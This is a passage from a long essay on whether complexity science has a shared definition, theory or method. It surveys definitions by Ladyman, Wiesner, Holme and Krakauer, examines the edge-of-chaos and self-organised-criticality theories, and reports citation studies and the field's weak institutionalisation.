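| Many parts | Yes | No | A gas |

Ladyman and colleagues argue that a complex system need not be nonlinear, although many people consider nonlinearity essential. A system is linear if adding two solutions of its equations, or multiplying one by any number, gives another solution. One of their reasons is that much of complexity science is about networks, which researchers describe with matrices, and matrices are linear. This isn't a strong argument, because the matrix records which parts are connected, and whatever spreads through the network can still obey nonlinear equations, as an epidemic does when it starts to run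 out of people to infect. Their other example, complex systems with quantum dynamics, is better, because the basic equation of quantum mechanics is linear.

Part of the dispute is about what "nonlinearity" means. Henschen (2021), in *Complexity Features, (Putative) Truisms, and the Ising Model*, separates several meanings. If nonlinearity is a property of equations, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. If it means that the parts together do something different from the sum of what each does alone, every complex system has it, but so do some simple ones. Henschen adds that many physicists and engineers would first mention chaos, the extreme sensitivity to initial conditions that makes some systems unpredictable. But chaos in the strict sense occurs only in deterministic systems, and complexity scientists study many systems with an element of chance, such as the harvester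 ant model.

A part of a system receives feedback if the way its neighbours later behave towards it depends on how it behaved earlier. When a bird in a flock changes course, its neighbours adjust, and the bird then responds to them. James Watt's steam engine governor shows that feedback is not sufficient to make a system complex. Two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine's shaft. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. This is a clear case of feedback, but Ladyman and colleagues deny that the governor is complex, because "it has a central controller who sets up the machine". That reason is odd, since the governor works without the engineer once the engine is running. A simpler reason is that the governor has very few parts.

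The requirement that a complex system have no central control also makes companies hard to classify. Ladyman and colleagues regard a stock market as highly complex but leave open whether a company is a complex system, since a chief executive controls it to some extent.

They call emergence "a notoriously murky notion" and would rather keep it out of a definition, partly because emergence could mean an increase in complexity, which would make the definition circular. They do accept that a complex system must have some higher-level order that is hard to derive from the parts. But an ideal gas also has such order, since its molecules collectively obey simple laws of pressure and temperature.

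Researchers disagree even on whether a complex system must have many parts. Ladyman and colleagues admit that "many" is vague, just as it is vague how many birds make a flock. *Complex Philosophy* (2001) rejects the condition and cites a symbiosis between two animals as a complex system. In later work, Wiesner and Ladyman count interactions as well as elements, because in a small group of swarming animals the number of interactions matters more than the number of animals.

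Ladyman and colleagues ended by tentatively defining a complex system as one in which many elements interact in a disordered way, producing robust organisation and memory. They considered these conditions necessary but warned that even together they might not be sufficient. This did not trouble them much, because they could think of hardly any important scientific concept that had been analysed into necessary and sufficient conditions. They also offered a definition based on a measure, in which a system is complex if it can generate data with high statistical complexity.

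### Conditions and products

In their 2020 book, also called *What Is a Complex System?*, Ladyman and Wiesner replaced the single list with two groups, the conditions a system needs for complexity to arise and the products that emerge from those conditions. This gives the murky word "emergence" a fairly definite meaning, which Henschen considers one of the book's main achievements.

| Conditions for complexity | Products of complexity |
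|---|---|
| Many elements | Nonlinearity |
| Many interactions | Self-organisation |
| Disorder | Robustness of order |
| Non-equilibrium (openness to the environment) | Nested structure |
| Feedback | Robustness of function (functional systems only) |
| | Adaptive behaviour (functional systems only) |
| | Modularity (functional systems only) |
| | Memory (functional systems only) |

Wiesner and Ladyman's rule is that a complex system meets all the conditions and has at least one of the products. The last four products occur only in "functional" systems, whose parts or behaviour serve some function, as in living things. Non-living systems can still qualify through the other four. Wiesner and Ladyman include the universe, and many kinds of matter when they undergo a phase transition, such as when water freezes or a magnet loses its magnetism.

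They also distinguish the order of a complex system from the order it produces. In a beehive, the division of labour among the bees is part of the system, while the honeycomb is a static product. A snowflake is likewise a product of the weather, so its intricate shape doesn't make it a complex system.

Within a decade of the paper with Lambert, the same two people had noticeably changed their answer. The earlier definition required every complex system to have memory, but the book's doesn't require it of non-living ones. The book also adds non-equilibrium as a requirement. The paper presented statistical complexity as the measure that best captured the idea of complexity, but in the book, as Henschen reports, it is one of the classic measures that don't belong in a practitioner's tool kit.

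Henschen's main objection is to Ladyman and Wiesner's claim that complex systems form a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not scientists find it useful. He argues that to defend this claim they would have to state necessary and sufficient conditions, and he found no sufficient ones in the book. The one-sentence rule in Wiesner and Ladyman's article does have the right form, but it may not pick out a natural kind, because a system needs only one of the products to qualify and the products are so different. A pan of water on a stove may qualify through self-organisation alone, which would put it in the same category as a human brain.

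### Do the definitions agree after all?

The network scientist Petter Holme thinks the disagreement is mostly an illusion. In *What complexity science is, and why* (2021), he remarks that books on complexity keep offering definitions and then apologising for them. The more of these books he read, the less justified the apologies seemed, and he concludes that the definers agree "like one big happy family". For example, in 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described a complex system as "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Almost 60 years later, Leo Torres and colleagues defined it as a collection of many objects or agents that interact in a non-trivial way.

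Holme blames the appearance of disagreement on the word "complexity", which people use both for the field and for the things its members measure in particular systems. Mitchell, for instance, wrote that the sciences of complexity can become one science only if people find out how the different notions of complexity are related. Holme replies that the field already works as a unit, and that those notions are topics for research within it. He argues that nobody should expect a definition of the field to list everything its members have discovered, because it has to leave room for future discoveries.

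His reading gets support even from Peter Corning, a sceptic who argued in *Complexity is Just a Word!* that a complex wine and a complex machine are complex in different ways, and that no single formula covers both. Corning predicted that a grand unifying definition would add very little to knowledge. Yet he says the word often implies many parts, many relationships among them, and combined effects that are hard to predict, which is close to Simon's description.

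Recent definitions also sound alike:

- *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) simply reprints Simon's.
- *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard definition, but reports wide agreement that a complex system has many interacting components and behaves very differently from the sum of them.
- Dodds (2025), in *The Three Books of Science*, requires many interconnected parts, no dominant central control and, "crucially", emergent behaviour.
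- *Resilience* (2026) refers to a large number of strongly interacting elements.

Holme is right that a common formula exists and that it has lasted, but it leaves two matters unsettled.

Researchers disagree about whether a complex system must show emergence. Torres and colleagues and Dodds require it, while Ladyman and Wiesner require at least one emergent product. Holme considers it unnecessary. He argues that finding out whether a system has emergent properties should itself count as complexity science, so the criterion should be what the system is, not how it behaves. This seems sensible for defining a field, since a doctor who investigates a suspected epidemic and finds none has still done epidemiology. But his criterion makes the category of complex systems larger than the others intend.

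The meaning of "nonsimple" is also unsettled. Simon adds that in such systems it is "not a trivial matter" to infer the properties of the whole from the parts and the laws of their interaction. Complexity then depends partly on how hard the inference is, and nobody has said how hard it must be. Holme concedes that his argument assumes a generous reading of "non-trivial interactions". Researchers who accept the same definition may therefore still disagree about which systems it covers.

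### Does a complex system need a purpose?

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute defines complex systems much more narrowly. He told the physicist Sean Carroll that complexity scientists study "teleonomic matter", which he explains as "matter with purpose". He thinks all complex systems "internally encode the world in which they live". A microbe does this in its genome and an animal in its brain.

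Krakauer explains the idea by criticising a popular picture of evolution, in which a population moves across a landscape like a ball rolling uphill, and height represents fitness. He would replace the ball with a map that improves as the population explores. An adapted organism, unlike a ball, holds some record of its surroundings, which one could read by opening it up. On this account, adaptation means extracting such information from the world and storing it.

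Carroll suggested that the Milky Way might be a complex system. Krakauer answered that it isn't one, and that self-organising patterns like those in a hurricane are important but "not sufficient". In its early days the Santa Fe Institute distinguished complex systems from complex *adaptive* systems, and hurricanes could belong to the first group. Krakauer thinks this distinction has become irrelevant. When Carroll asked whether Krakauer's position was heterodox or an emerging consensus, Krakauer replied with a history of the field, starting with Warren Weaver, a mathematician who in 1948 contrasted the "organized complexity" of life with the disorganised complexity of a gas.

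In a 2025 interview with Paul Middlebrooks, *David Krakauer reflects on the foundations and future of complexity science*, Krakauer used the phrase "problem-solving matter" and said that the field studies machines, whether engineered or evolved. He also said the institute had asked researchers to name the papers most typical of complexity science for a four-volume collection. Their suggestions were surprisingly concentrated, and the collection included just under 90 papers. This suggests that these researchers recognise the same body of work, even if they would define its subject differently.

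Krakauer dislikes definitions that list features, because many things in the universe are noisy, distributed and networked. Ernesto Estrada dislikes them too. In *What is a Complex System, After All?* (2023), Estrada argues that a mature field still lacks a clear definition of its main object, and proposes one based on the work of the French thinker Edgar Morin. Under this definition, a system is complex if the identities of the parts and the whole are inseparable, because each makes the other what it is. For example, an ant is a forager only because it belongs to a colony, while a nitrogen molecule is the same among other molecules as it is on its own.

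This has the advantage of being a single criterion rather than a list, but the difficulty now lies in defining "identity". Estrada's case against lists also relies on a doubtful reading of Ladyman and colleagues, whom Estrada cites as having shown that nonlinearity, feedback, spontaneous order, and robustness and lack of central control are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity. In their preprint, they conclude this only about nonlinearity and judge the others necessary, at least in systems that change over time.

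Mazzocchi (2025), in *An Investigation Into the Notion of Complex Systems*, gives up the search for conditions that hold for every complex system. He proposes a "networked notion" that allows for different types, based on how systems are organised and interact with their environment. One type forms stable patterns through self-reinforcing dynamics. His example is Bénard convection, in which a liquid heated from below organises itself into regular rolling cells. Krakauer's definition would exclude this type.

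### Five test cases

Applying three of the definitions to the same five systems shows how much the differences matter. The three are the formula that Holme finds in Simon and Torres, Ladyman and Wiesner's rule, and Krakauer's criterion. Some of the classifications are the definers' own, and the rest are inferred from the wording of their definitions.

| System | Many parts, nonsimple interactions | All conditions and at least one product | Purposeful, encodes its world |
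|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas | No | No | No |
| Chaotic pendulum | No | No | No |
| Steam-engine governor | No | No | Probably |
| Magnet at a phase transition | Probably | Yes as an example, doubtful under the rule | No |
| Ant colony | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ideal gas has an enormous number of molecules, but they hardly interact, so it fails the first definition. It fails the second because it has no feedback, and it has no purpose. The pendulum can be very unpredictable, but it has too few parts to meet the first two definitions, and it stores no information about its surroundings.

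The ant colony easily qualifies as a complex system. Its many ants meet at random, their encounters provide feedback, and the colony is open to its environment and adapts to it. It also meets Krakauer's requirement of an internal record of the world, since in the model by Prabhakar and colleagues, the rate at which ants leave the nest reflects how plentiful seeds have recently been.

Whether the governor counts as a complex system depends on the definition. The first two exclude it because it has only a handful of parts with simple connections. But it has a purpose, and the angle of its arms represents the speed of the engine. Krakauer treats it as part of the field's origins. He told Carroll that James Clerk Maxwell founded control theory with a paper on governors in 1868, and that Darwin and Wallace's presentation of natural selection compared the process to a governor. It is unclear whether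 the angle of two arms amounts to encoding a world, since the governor keeps no record of past speeds.

For the magnet, physicists use the Ising model. It is a grid of sites, each with a value s of +1 or −1, and neighbouring sites tend to take the same value because this lowers the energy:

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

The sum covers all pairs of neighbours, and J is a positive number that sets the strength of the interaction. At low temperatures most sites have the same value, which corresponds to a magnetised piece of iron. At high temperatures heat randomises the values. At the critical temperature in between, matching sites form clusters of every size, and distant sites influence each other even though only neighbours interact directly.

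Whether this is "nonsimple" depends on whether one considers the interaction between two sites, which is about as simple as it could be, or its more complicated consequences. According to McKenzie, it took decades of debate and study to establish that short-range interactions can produce long-range order. The magnet therefore qualifies by Simon's test of how hard the inference is.

The magnet should be an easy case under Ladyman and Wiesner's rule, since they name phase transitions as an example. Henschen checked the Ising model of a magnet against their features and had difficulty with several. The magnet has many parts, feedback and nested structure. But non-equilibrium is a required condition, and the magnet is out of equilibrium only when the temperature changes abruptly. It is also unclear whether its order is spontaneous, because someone has to set the temperature from outside. The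 order is hardly robust either, since a small change of temperature destroys it. One could keep the example by counting any exchange of heat with the surroundings as "openness", but almost everything on Earth would then meet that condition.

Krakauer's criterion excludes magnets, which have no goals and don't model anything. *Predictability of Complex Systems* also goes beyond self-organisation by including adaptability among the core characteristics, although magnets have several of the others.

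Few complexity scientists work on anything like the governor, so it is a marginal case. Phase transitions matter more to the field. In 1998, *Complexity is Just a Word!* reported that a number of researchers, especially around the Santa Fe Institute, saw them as the key to complexity. The 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded for contributions to the understanding of complex systems, went to Giorgio Parisi for work on disordered materials and to Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann for climate models. Neither a disordered magnet nor the climate has a purpose. The Santa Fe Institute is also divided. Dodds, who is affiliated with it, illustrates emergence by saying "there's no hurricane in a water molecule", but the institute's president excludes hurricanes.

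The disagreement may matter little in everyday research. Krakauer calls self-organising patterns "very important elements", and a physicist who studies magnets can work with a biologist who studies ants even if they disagree about what a complex system is. It matters more for general claims. A law of all complex systems would have to hold for magnets and hurricanes on Ladyman and Wiesner's account, but only for things that store and use information about their surroundings on Krakauer's.

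## Does complexity science have a common theory or method?

Complexity scientists could do without a definition if they had laws that held for both ants and markets, or a distinctive method. The computer scientist John Holland expected such laws to exist. In a 1993 lecture that Horgan quotes, Holland listed economies, ecologies, embryos, immune systems, nervous systems and computer networks, all of which the Santa Fe Institute called complex adaptive systems. He said the name expressed an "intuition" that general principles govern the behaviour of all these systems, and that these principles would help with problems as different as AIDS and trade imbalances.

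Physicists had some reason to share this hope. Near a phase transition, such as the one in the Ising model of a magnet, most details of a material stop mattering. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015) explains that many different interactions between neighbouring parts lead to the same large-scale behaviour, and that physicists have had a mathematical account of why since the 1970s. If ant colonies and markets were in a similar state, they might obey common laws too. Two well-known candidates for a general theory, the edge of chaos and self-organised criticality, grew out of this idea.

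### The edge of chaos

Christopher Langton and Norman Packard proposed that systems process information best in a narrow region between rigid order and randomness, which Packard named the edge of chaos. They studied cellular automata. The simplest kind is a ring of cells, each with the value 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update at once according to a fixed table, which gives a cell's next value for each possible pattern in its neighbourhood. For example, each cell might take the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The table then has eight entries, of which four (111, 110, 101 and 011) give a 1 and the rest give a 0.

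Langton described each table by a number, λ, which for automata with two values is the share of entries that give a 1. The majority rule has a λ of 0.5. If λ is 0, every cell turns to 0 at the first step and nothing changes afterwards. Langton sampled many automata and found that as λ rose from 0, their typical behaviour changed from fixed patterns to repeating ones, then to long-lived complicated patterns, and finally to apparent randomness. With two values, the sequence runs backwards as λ rises from 0.5 to 1, because the zeros and ones swap roles. There are therefore two critical regions, one on each side of 0.5.

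Langton argued that these regions were important because any computation has to store information and pass it on. A complex computation has to do both over long distances and periods of time, which he expected to be most likely near the transition to chaos.

Packard tested the idea in 1988 with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a population of solutions by selection, recombination and mutation. The automata had to turn every cell into a one if more than half the cells started as ones, and into a zero otherwise. This is hard because each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side, not on the whole row. Packard started with rules spread evenly across all values of λ. After 100 generations, about 66% of the rules were in the critical regions, around 0.25 and 0.80. He concluded that evolution tends to select rules near the edge of chaos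 when a task requires complex computation.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, described a similar experiment with very different results. They started with 100 rules, tested each on 300 random rows of 149 cells, kept the better half and bred 50 replacements from it. They repeated this for 100 generations and ran this process 30 times. Only 5 of the 3,000 final rules were in the critical regions, according to their shorter account, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*. The rest clustered around λ values of 0.43 and 0.57.

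They also explained why the best rules for this task should have a λ close to 0.5. The task treats zeros and ones alike, but a rule with a low λ tends to turn ones into zeros. If a row starts with slightly more ones than zeros, such a rule may leave it with more zeros and give the wrong answer. A rule designed by hand by other researchers, with a λ of exactly 0.5, did better than any evolved rule. Mitchell and her co-authors did not know why Packard's results differed, but they suspected features of his program that he had not reported, such as a much higher mutation rate and regular injections of new random rules.

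This argument is more damaging than the failed replication because it would hold even if Packard's results had been replicated. It refutes the claim that every rule capable of complex computation lies near a critical value of λ. Mitchell and colleagues added that they had not disproved a looser connection between computation and phase transitions, for which other systems provided some evidence. They could not test this looser claim because nobody had stated it precisely. Each task needs its own range of λ, so no single task can settle the matter, and "edge of chaos" had no rigorous definition. Mitchell complained to Horgan that its supporters kept changing the definition in response to criticism, which made it "a moving target". The lack of a settled definition of "edge of chaos", not of "complexity", held up research here.

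In his notes *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")*, last updated in April 2025, Shalizi now counts the edge of chaos among the ideas that "did not pan out". He has been associated with the Santa Fe Institute since 1997.

### Self-organised criticality

A magnet reaches its critical point only if something outside it sets the temperature. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to a critical point by themselves and stay there. They called this self-organised criticality and illustrated it with a pile of sand.

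In the standard computer model, each square of a grid holds a few grains. A square that reaches four grains topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge disappear. The computer adds one grain at a time and waits for the toppling to stop. If all nine squares of a three-by-three grid hold three grains, one more grain on the middle square sets off ten topplings, and 12 grains fall off the edge. If the middle square held only two grains, the extra grain would cause no topplings.

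The pile builds up until avalanches remove grains as fast as new ones arrive. Avalanches then come in all sizes up to the limit set by the grid, and their sizes roughly follow a power law:

P(s) ∝ 1 / s^τ

P(s) is the probability of an avalanche of size s, and τ is a constant. If τ is 1.2, an avalanche of 10 grains is about 16 times as likely as one of 100, and an avalanche of 1,000 grains is about 16 times as likely as one of 10,000. Unlike human height, avalanche size has no typical value.

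Bak saw the same pattern in earthquakes, stock-market fluctuations, extinctions and brain waves, and told Horgan that "there must be a theory here". It would explain why small earthquakes are common and large ones rare, and why markets crash. He expected such work to turn economics, psychology and evolutionary biology into hard sciences within years.

Experiments on real piles gave mixed results. Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago found that their sandpile alternated between standing still and producing large avalanches, and did not follow a power law. Bak replied that other experiments supported him. Manna's *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* also reports that only some laboratory tests found criticality. One likely reason others did not is that sand starts to slide at a steeper angle than the one at which it stops, so a lot of it moves once it starts. *Patterns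 and Collective Behavior in Granular Media*, a review of the physics of grains, gives this as a reason to think that real sandpiles should not be critical in the strict sense. The size of the pile may also matter. *Breakdown of Self-Organized Criticality* presents two models in which small piles look almost critical, but large avalanches dominate as the piles grow.

Experiments with rice were more successful than those with sand. Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues (1996), in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice*, found self-organised criticality in piles of long grains but not in piles of rounder ones. *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (2003) also found it in a three-dimensional rice pile. The avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent τ of 1.21, and the largest avalanches grew with the size of the system, as the theory requires.

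These experiments are good evidence that self-organised criticality can happen outside a computer, but they weaken the case for a general theory. Much of the idea's appeal was that the details of a system should not matter. Frette and colleagues concluded that they do, because the outcome depends on how the moving grains lose energy. If the shape of the grains determines whether the theory applies to a pile of rice, we can't assume that it applies to a stock market.

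A power law in market data would not settle the question either. According to Watkins and colleagues, the theory is about correlations between distant parts of a system, but these are hard to measure, so researchers often used event sizes instead. Some sandpile models, however, produce power-law avalanches without any correlations in space, and other processes can produce power laws too. Horgan makes a similar point about the bell curve, which fits both intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies, although few scientists would look for a common cause.

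Watkins and colleagues still defend self-organised criticality as a strong and relevant theory. They separate the original claim, that some systems in nature tune themselves to a phase transition, from the much bolder claims that such self-tuning explains all fractals (patterns that look similar at every scale) or all power laws. They say the bolder claims have long been known to be wrong. They think evidence for the original claim is accumulating, but that only computer models have confirmed it beyond dispute. They also credit the idea with helping physicists understand solar flares and the aurora.

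Unlike the edge of chaos, self-organised criticality had a fairly precise definition from the start. Some of the controversy came from confusion about its claims, but a clear definition could not have made the theory universal.

### Is a unified theory worth looking for?

By 1995, several scientists Horgan interviewed had given up on unification or had never believed in it. Herbert Simon thought that people who talked about great theories had been "infected with mathematics", and predicted a bust. Rolf Landauer accused complexity scientists of looking for a "magic criterion" that doesn't exist. Neither gave much of an argument in the remarks Horgan printed. Mitchell accepted that one can say all complex systems are aspects of the same principles, but she didn't think that saying so would help anyone study them.

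Philip Anderson had the most developed objection. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", he argued that nature has levels and that each needs new laws and concepts, so psychology is not just applied biology. Complexity scientists adopted the title as a slogan. But if Anderson is right, a principle that works for molecules may not work for minds, as he told Horgan. He did accept that some principles, such as those of thermodynamics, apply very widely. In 2011 he praised self-organised criticality as having "paradigmatic value" for the physics of the future, while denying that it was the one right solution. His objection to a theory of everything leaves room for ideas that apply to many systems but not all.

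The Santa Fe Institute gave up looking for a general theory around the time of Horgan's article, but some of its affiliates still expect general principles. Dodds wrote in October 2025 that universal mechanisms, patterns and dynamics "appear across disparate systems". His example is that one set of equations describes the motion of water, air, the Earth and maple syrup. This is a real case of universality, but all four flow, so it doesn't show that anything similar connects ants with markets. Dodds also argues that researchers now have far more data and computing power than before, which is a reason to keep looking but not evidence of what they will find.

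Shalizi's candidate is computational mechanics, the approach behind statistical complexity. He calls it the closest anyone has come to a general and rigorous way of tackling complexity. Researchers can apply it to both neurons and the weather, but it doesn't identify what the two have in common, so it is closer to a shared method than a shared theory.

### What complexity scientists cite

Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, looked for signs of a universal theory in the field's publications. They were not hostile outsiders, as most of them belonged to the complex systems institute in Lyon. In December 2008 they collected the records of 215,305 articles from a large database, and they based their main map on the 141,098 that had appeared since 2000. They linked any two articles that cited some of the same works. The strength of a link was

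ω = shared references / √(references in one article × references in the other)

Two articles with 20 and 45 references, six of them shared, would have a link of strength 6/√(20 × 45), or 0.2. A program then sorted the articles into communities with more links inside them than expected by chance, and split most of these communities into subfields.

Grauwin and colleagues reasoned that if the field had a universal theory, the map should have a central group of theoretical works connected to the other groups. Instead, they found several modelling fields in the centre, including neural networks, dynamical systems and complex networks, with experimental fields around the edges.

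They also calculated how much each cited work contributed to the links between subfields. *Numerical Recipes*, a handbook of programming routines for scientific calculations, contributed the most, at 1.25% of the total. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on information theory contributed 0.61%, and a 1953 paper on Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to solve problems too hard to solve exactly, contributed 0.51%. The next two works were books on self-organisation. Grauwin and colleagues concluded that the field's coherence comes from computational techniques and adaptations of the idea of self-organisation, not from a universal theory.

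These percentages are small, so the handbook does not hold the field together. The 20 works that contributed most also include a cell biology textbook and Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which suggests that some of the links have little to do with complexity.

Papers that pointed to universal mechanisms had a narrower reach than their fame suggests. A 2002 review of complex networks by Réka Albert and Albert-László Barabási was the most cited work of the period, but it linked only two communities, complex networks and self-organised criticality. Grauwin and colleagues write that over 90% of the citations to this review and to Bak's 1987 paper came from modellers, so the mechanisms may be universal only "for theorists". But in their own counts, physics journals accounted for 72% of the citations to Bak's paper, and physics and mathematics for 80% of those to the review. Adding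 fields such as geoscience and applied mathematics brings the figure for Bak's paper above 90%, but not all geoscientists are modellers. The counts still show that most of those who cited these papers were theorists.

In the 1980s many people considered self-organisation a universal key to understanding nature, and it led to active research on cell skeletons, crystal growth, molecules and swarms. By the 2000s these subfields had become almost unrelated. The program placed them in different disciplines, and no work was among the ten most cited in all of them. Grauwin and colleagues call self-organisation a "banner" that becomes productive only when researchers connect it to specific materials and techniques.

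The study has serious limits. Its data end in 2008. The search keywords came from discussions with experts, mainly at the Lyon institute, and a different group might have chosen others. About 40% of the articles were included only because they contained both "control" and a word beginning with "complex". Most of these were biology papers with no direct connection to the field, and the resulting map has subfields for malaria and in vitro fertilisation. Grauwin and colleagues kept these papers as a test of their method and report that most ended up in a few communities at the edges. Citations are also an imperfect guide to shared theory, because scientists often stop citing ideas that everyone knows.

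Newer studies have used keywords rather than shared references, so they can't show whether *Numerical Recipes* still comes first, but they suggest that researchers have continued to diverge. *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords* (Araújo, Abreu and Louçã, 2023) compared articles from 2000–2004 and 2019–2023 in seven research areas. The number with "complexity" as a keyword rose about fourfold, while the total number of articles rose two and a half times. In the earlier period, authors tended to combine "complexity" with general concepts such as chaos, emergence and self-organisation. Later they more often combined it with topics from their own areas, such as biodiversity in biology and ageing in neuroscience. Sociologists were a partial exception, since they moved towards agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. The keyword is an imprecise measure, however,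 because in computer science and mathematics it mostly refers to computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers.

*Updating the Complex Systems Keyword Diagram Using Collective Feedback and Latest Literature* (Sayama, 2025) compares the topics people associate with complex systems to those in the scientific literature. "Emergence", "self-organization" and "chaos" came up often in textbooks, on websites and in replies on social media, but were missing from the 73 most relevant terms in publications. So were "agent-based modeling" and "cellular automata", two of the field's typical tools. "Networks", "dynamical systems" and "information" ranked highly in both. When Sayama mapped how the terms occur together, emergence and self-organization were near the centre, and the four clusters a program found overlapped heavily. This makes the field look more connected than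 it does in the map by Grauwin and colleagues, but Sayama chose the terms and permitted connections partly by hand, and says this would have heavily influenced the result.

### Trading zones

Even without a common theory, a biologist and a physicist can work together. Grauwin and colleagues explain this using the idea of a "trading zone", which they take from the historian of science Peter Galison. When two peoples with different languages want to trade, they develop a pidgin, a simplified language that is good enough for the purpose. In rare cases the pidgin grows into a full language, called a creole. Galison argued that scientists do something similar. After the Second World War, for example, theorists, experimenters, mathematicians and engineers came to communicate through Monte Carlo simulation, although they still disagreed about much else.

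The clearest case on the map was the analysis of data from DNA chips, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Biologists had more data than they could interpret, and computer scientists had methods for sorting it. The subfield that applied these methods to the data accounted for only 2.3% of the articles on neural networks but 46% of the links between neural networks and biology. Biologists cited its results, so they evidently found them useful.

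Other trading zones were more one-sided. Computational systems biology, which models the processes inside cells, accounted for about half of the links between biology and the study of dynamical systems. But these links were mostly modellers citing biologists, and many biologists seemed unaware of the models. Grauwin and colleagues found the same pattern for complex networks and self-organised criticality. Researchers in these fields cited experiments to justify their models, but the experimenters rarely cited the modellers. One exception was an introduction to networks that Barabási and the biologist Zoltán Oltvai wrote for biologists, who cited it widely.

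People in a trading zone need a tool or a concept, such as a DNA chip or a network, that both sides can use for their own purposes, but they don't need to agree on what complexity is. This helps explain how complexity scientists have cooperated for decades without a definition. It also means their cooperation is local. A physicist and a biologist who share a method for analysing genes have no particular link to someone who models markets.

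### A toolkit that other fields share

The remaining candidate for a common core is the field's set of tools. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent of Complexity Sciences* (Li Vigni, 2025) lists the main ones as dynamical systems, fractals and chaos, cellular automata, statistical physics, network theory, agent-based models and genetic algorithms. The Santa Fe Institute's summer schools began in 1988 and had taught more than a thousand students by 2010. Similar institutes around the world have adopted the same tools, and most of these institutes have no scientific equipment except computers.

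Most of these tools are older than the institute. Nicholas Metropolis, one of its founders, had helped develop Monte Carlo simulation at Los Alamos in the 1940s, and Holland published his book on genetic algorithms in 1975. A new field can make good use of old tools, but complexity scientists never had these to themselves. Astronomers and engineers also need *Numerical Recipes*, and physicists were using statistical physics long before anyone proposed a science of complexity. Horgan asked what would distinguish the Santa Fe Institute without its vision of unification. If its researchers were simply using computers to work on problems in their own fields, he asked, "Aren't all scientists doing that?"

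People can share the label of complexity science and many of its tools without belonging to the same field. Li Vigni describes two groups of researchers, at the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden and at a similar laboratory in Paris, who study complex systems mostly with statistical and condensed matter physics. Many of them are unaware of the Santa Fe Institute's influence or dismiss it, and they treat complexity as a topic within physics. These groups don't fit the argument that the field's combination of tools is distinctive, even if the separate tools are not, because few other researchers apply the same small set of models to epidemics, cities and immune systems.

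Some complexity scientists do laboratory work as well as computer modelling. BioEmergences, a laboratory near Paris, films developing embryos with advanced microscopes and combines the images with simulations. Li Vigni points out that other disciplines had long studied cities and living things without relying on computer models, though complexity scientists often say their subject requires them. He attributes the field's reliance on computers partly to physics, whose habits most of the founders brought with them, and partly to money and location. The founders wanted a large campus with facilities for all disciplines but could afford only a small building in a residential area of Santa Fe, where neighbours and the local authorities opposed potentially hazardous laboratories.

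If Li Vigni is right, the common method owes much to circumstance, and studying complex systems did not require it. The method is no less useful for that, and it gives people at complexity institutes a shared identity as "modellers" rather than experimenters. But a university that wants these skills can also hire a physicist or a computer scientist.

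## Did the missing definition keep complexity science from becoming a discipline?

Li Vigni reports that groups working on complex systems are very common in physics and mathematics faculties, but few degree programmes are primarily about complexity. The field falls short, to varying degrees, on all four signs of a discipline: degrees and textbooks, journals and societies, posts and careers, and outside recognition.

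### What the field has built

Complexity scientists have founded many institutes. There were only a couple in 1980, more than ten by 1994, twenty by 2001, forty by 2005 and sixty by 2010. The total comes from a rough list that the physicist and entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram put on his blog in 2012, so it doesn't cover later years. Li Vigni noticed that some centres no longer seem active, and he thinks the number is probably falling. Some institutes chose the name "complex systems" mainly because it was a convenient heading for teams from different disciplines.

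Degrees are much rarer. In 2021 Li Vigni named three PhD programmes. The one at the Open University in Britain concentrates on design and engineering, and the one at the University of Vermont on data science. Only the third, in Lisbon, seemed to cover the Santa Fe Institute's main theories and tools. Master's degrees were a little more common, but no programme taught all the specialties that use the complexity label. There were many introductory books but few handbooks.

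Members of the Santa Fe Institute also founded a journal, *Complexity*. It did poorly because researchers preferred the journals of their own disciplines, which get more citations. Europeans had more success with a scientific society, which grew out of a 2004 conference in Turin. An Italian physicist told Li Vigni that the society's conferences were useful for lobbying and created "a public notion of group identity".

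Permanent posts are scarce because most institutes rely on visitors. Dillon (2001) interviewed 12 researchers and administrators at the Santa Fe Institute for *Review of the Santa Fe Institute*, and reported that it had no tenured positions and that most resident researchers stayed for a few years at most. One of those interviewed, the physicist Mark Newman, was sorry that his time there was almost up after five years.

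Outside recognition is harder to judge. Foundations, companies and governments have paid for complexity research. A little over 20 years after its founding, the Santa Fe Institute wrote that people now viewed complexity science as a "legitimate, exciting frontier". That is the institute's own publicity, though it fits the field's wide cultural influence. But Li Vigni found no certified profession of complexity scientists that a government or company would turn to for a particular task.

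Little had changed by 2026, when Feliciangeli's *Living in Complexity* presented fieldwork from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, which opened in 2015. He writes that complexity science "never institutionalized into a discipline". Scientists at the Hub often struggled to feel at home in the field, yet they defined themselves in opposition to ordinary academic life. They saw the field's loose boundaries as both a difficulty and an opportunity. The study covers only one centre, but it shows that people were still building new institutes three decades after Santa Fe, and that a new institute did not solve the problem of belonging.

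### A platform for other disciplines

Few complexity scientists now want their field to become a discipline. Li Vigni conducted 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States. Of the 115 who were complexity scientists, only six, about 5%, still supported making it one. Five of the six were what he calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who raise money and set up institutions for the field.

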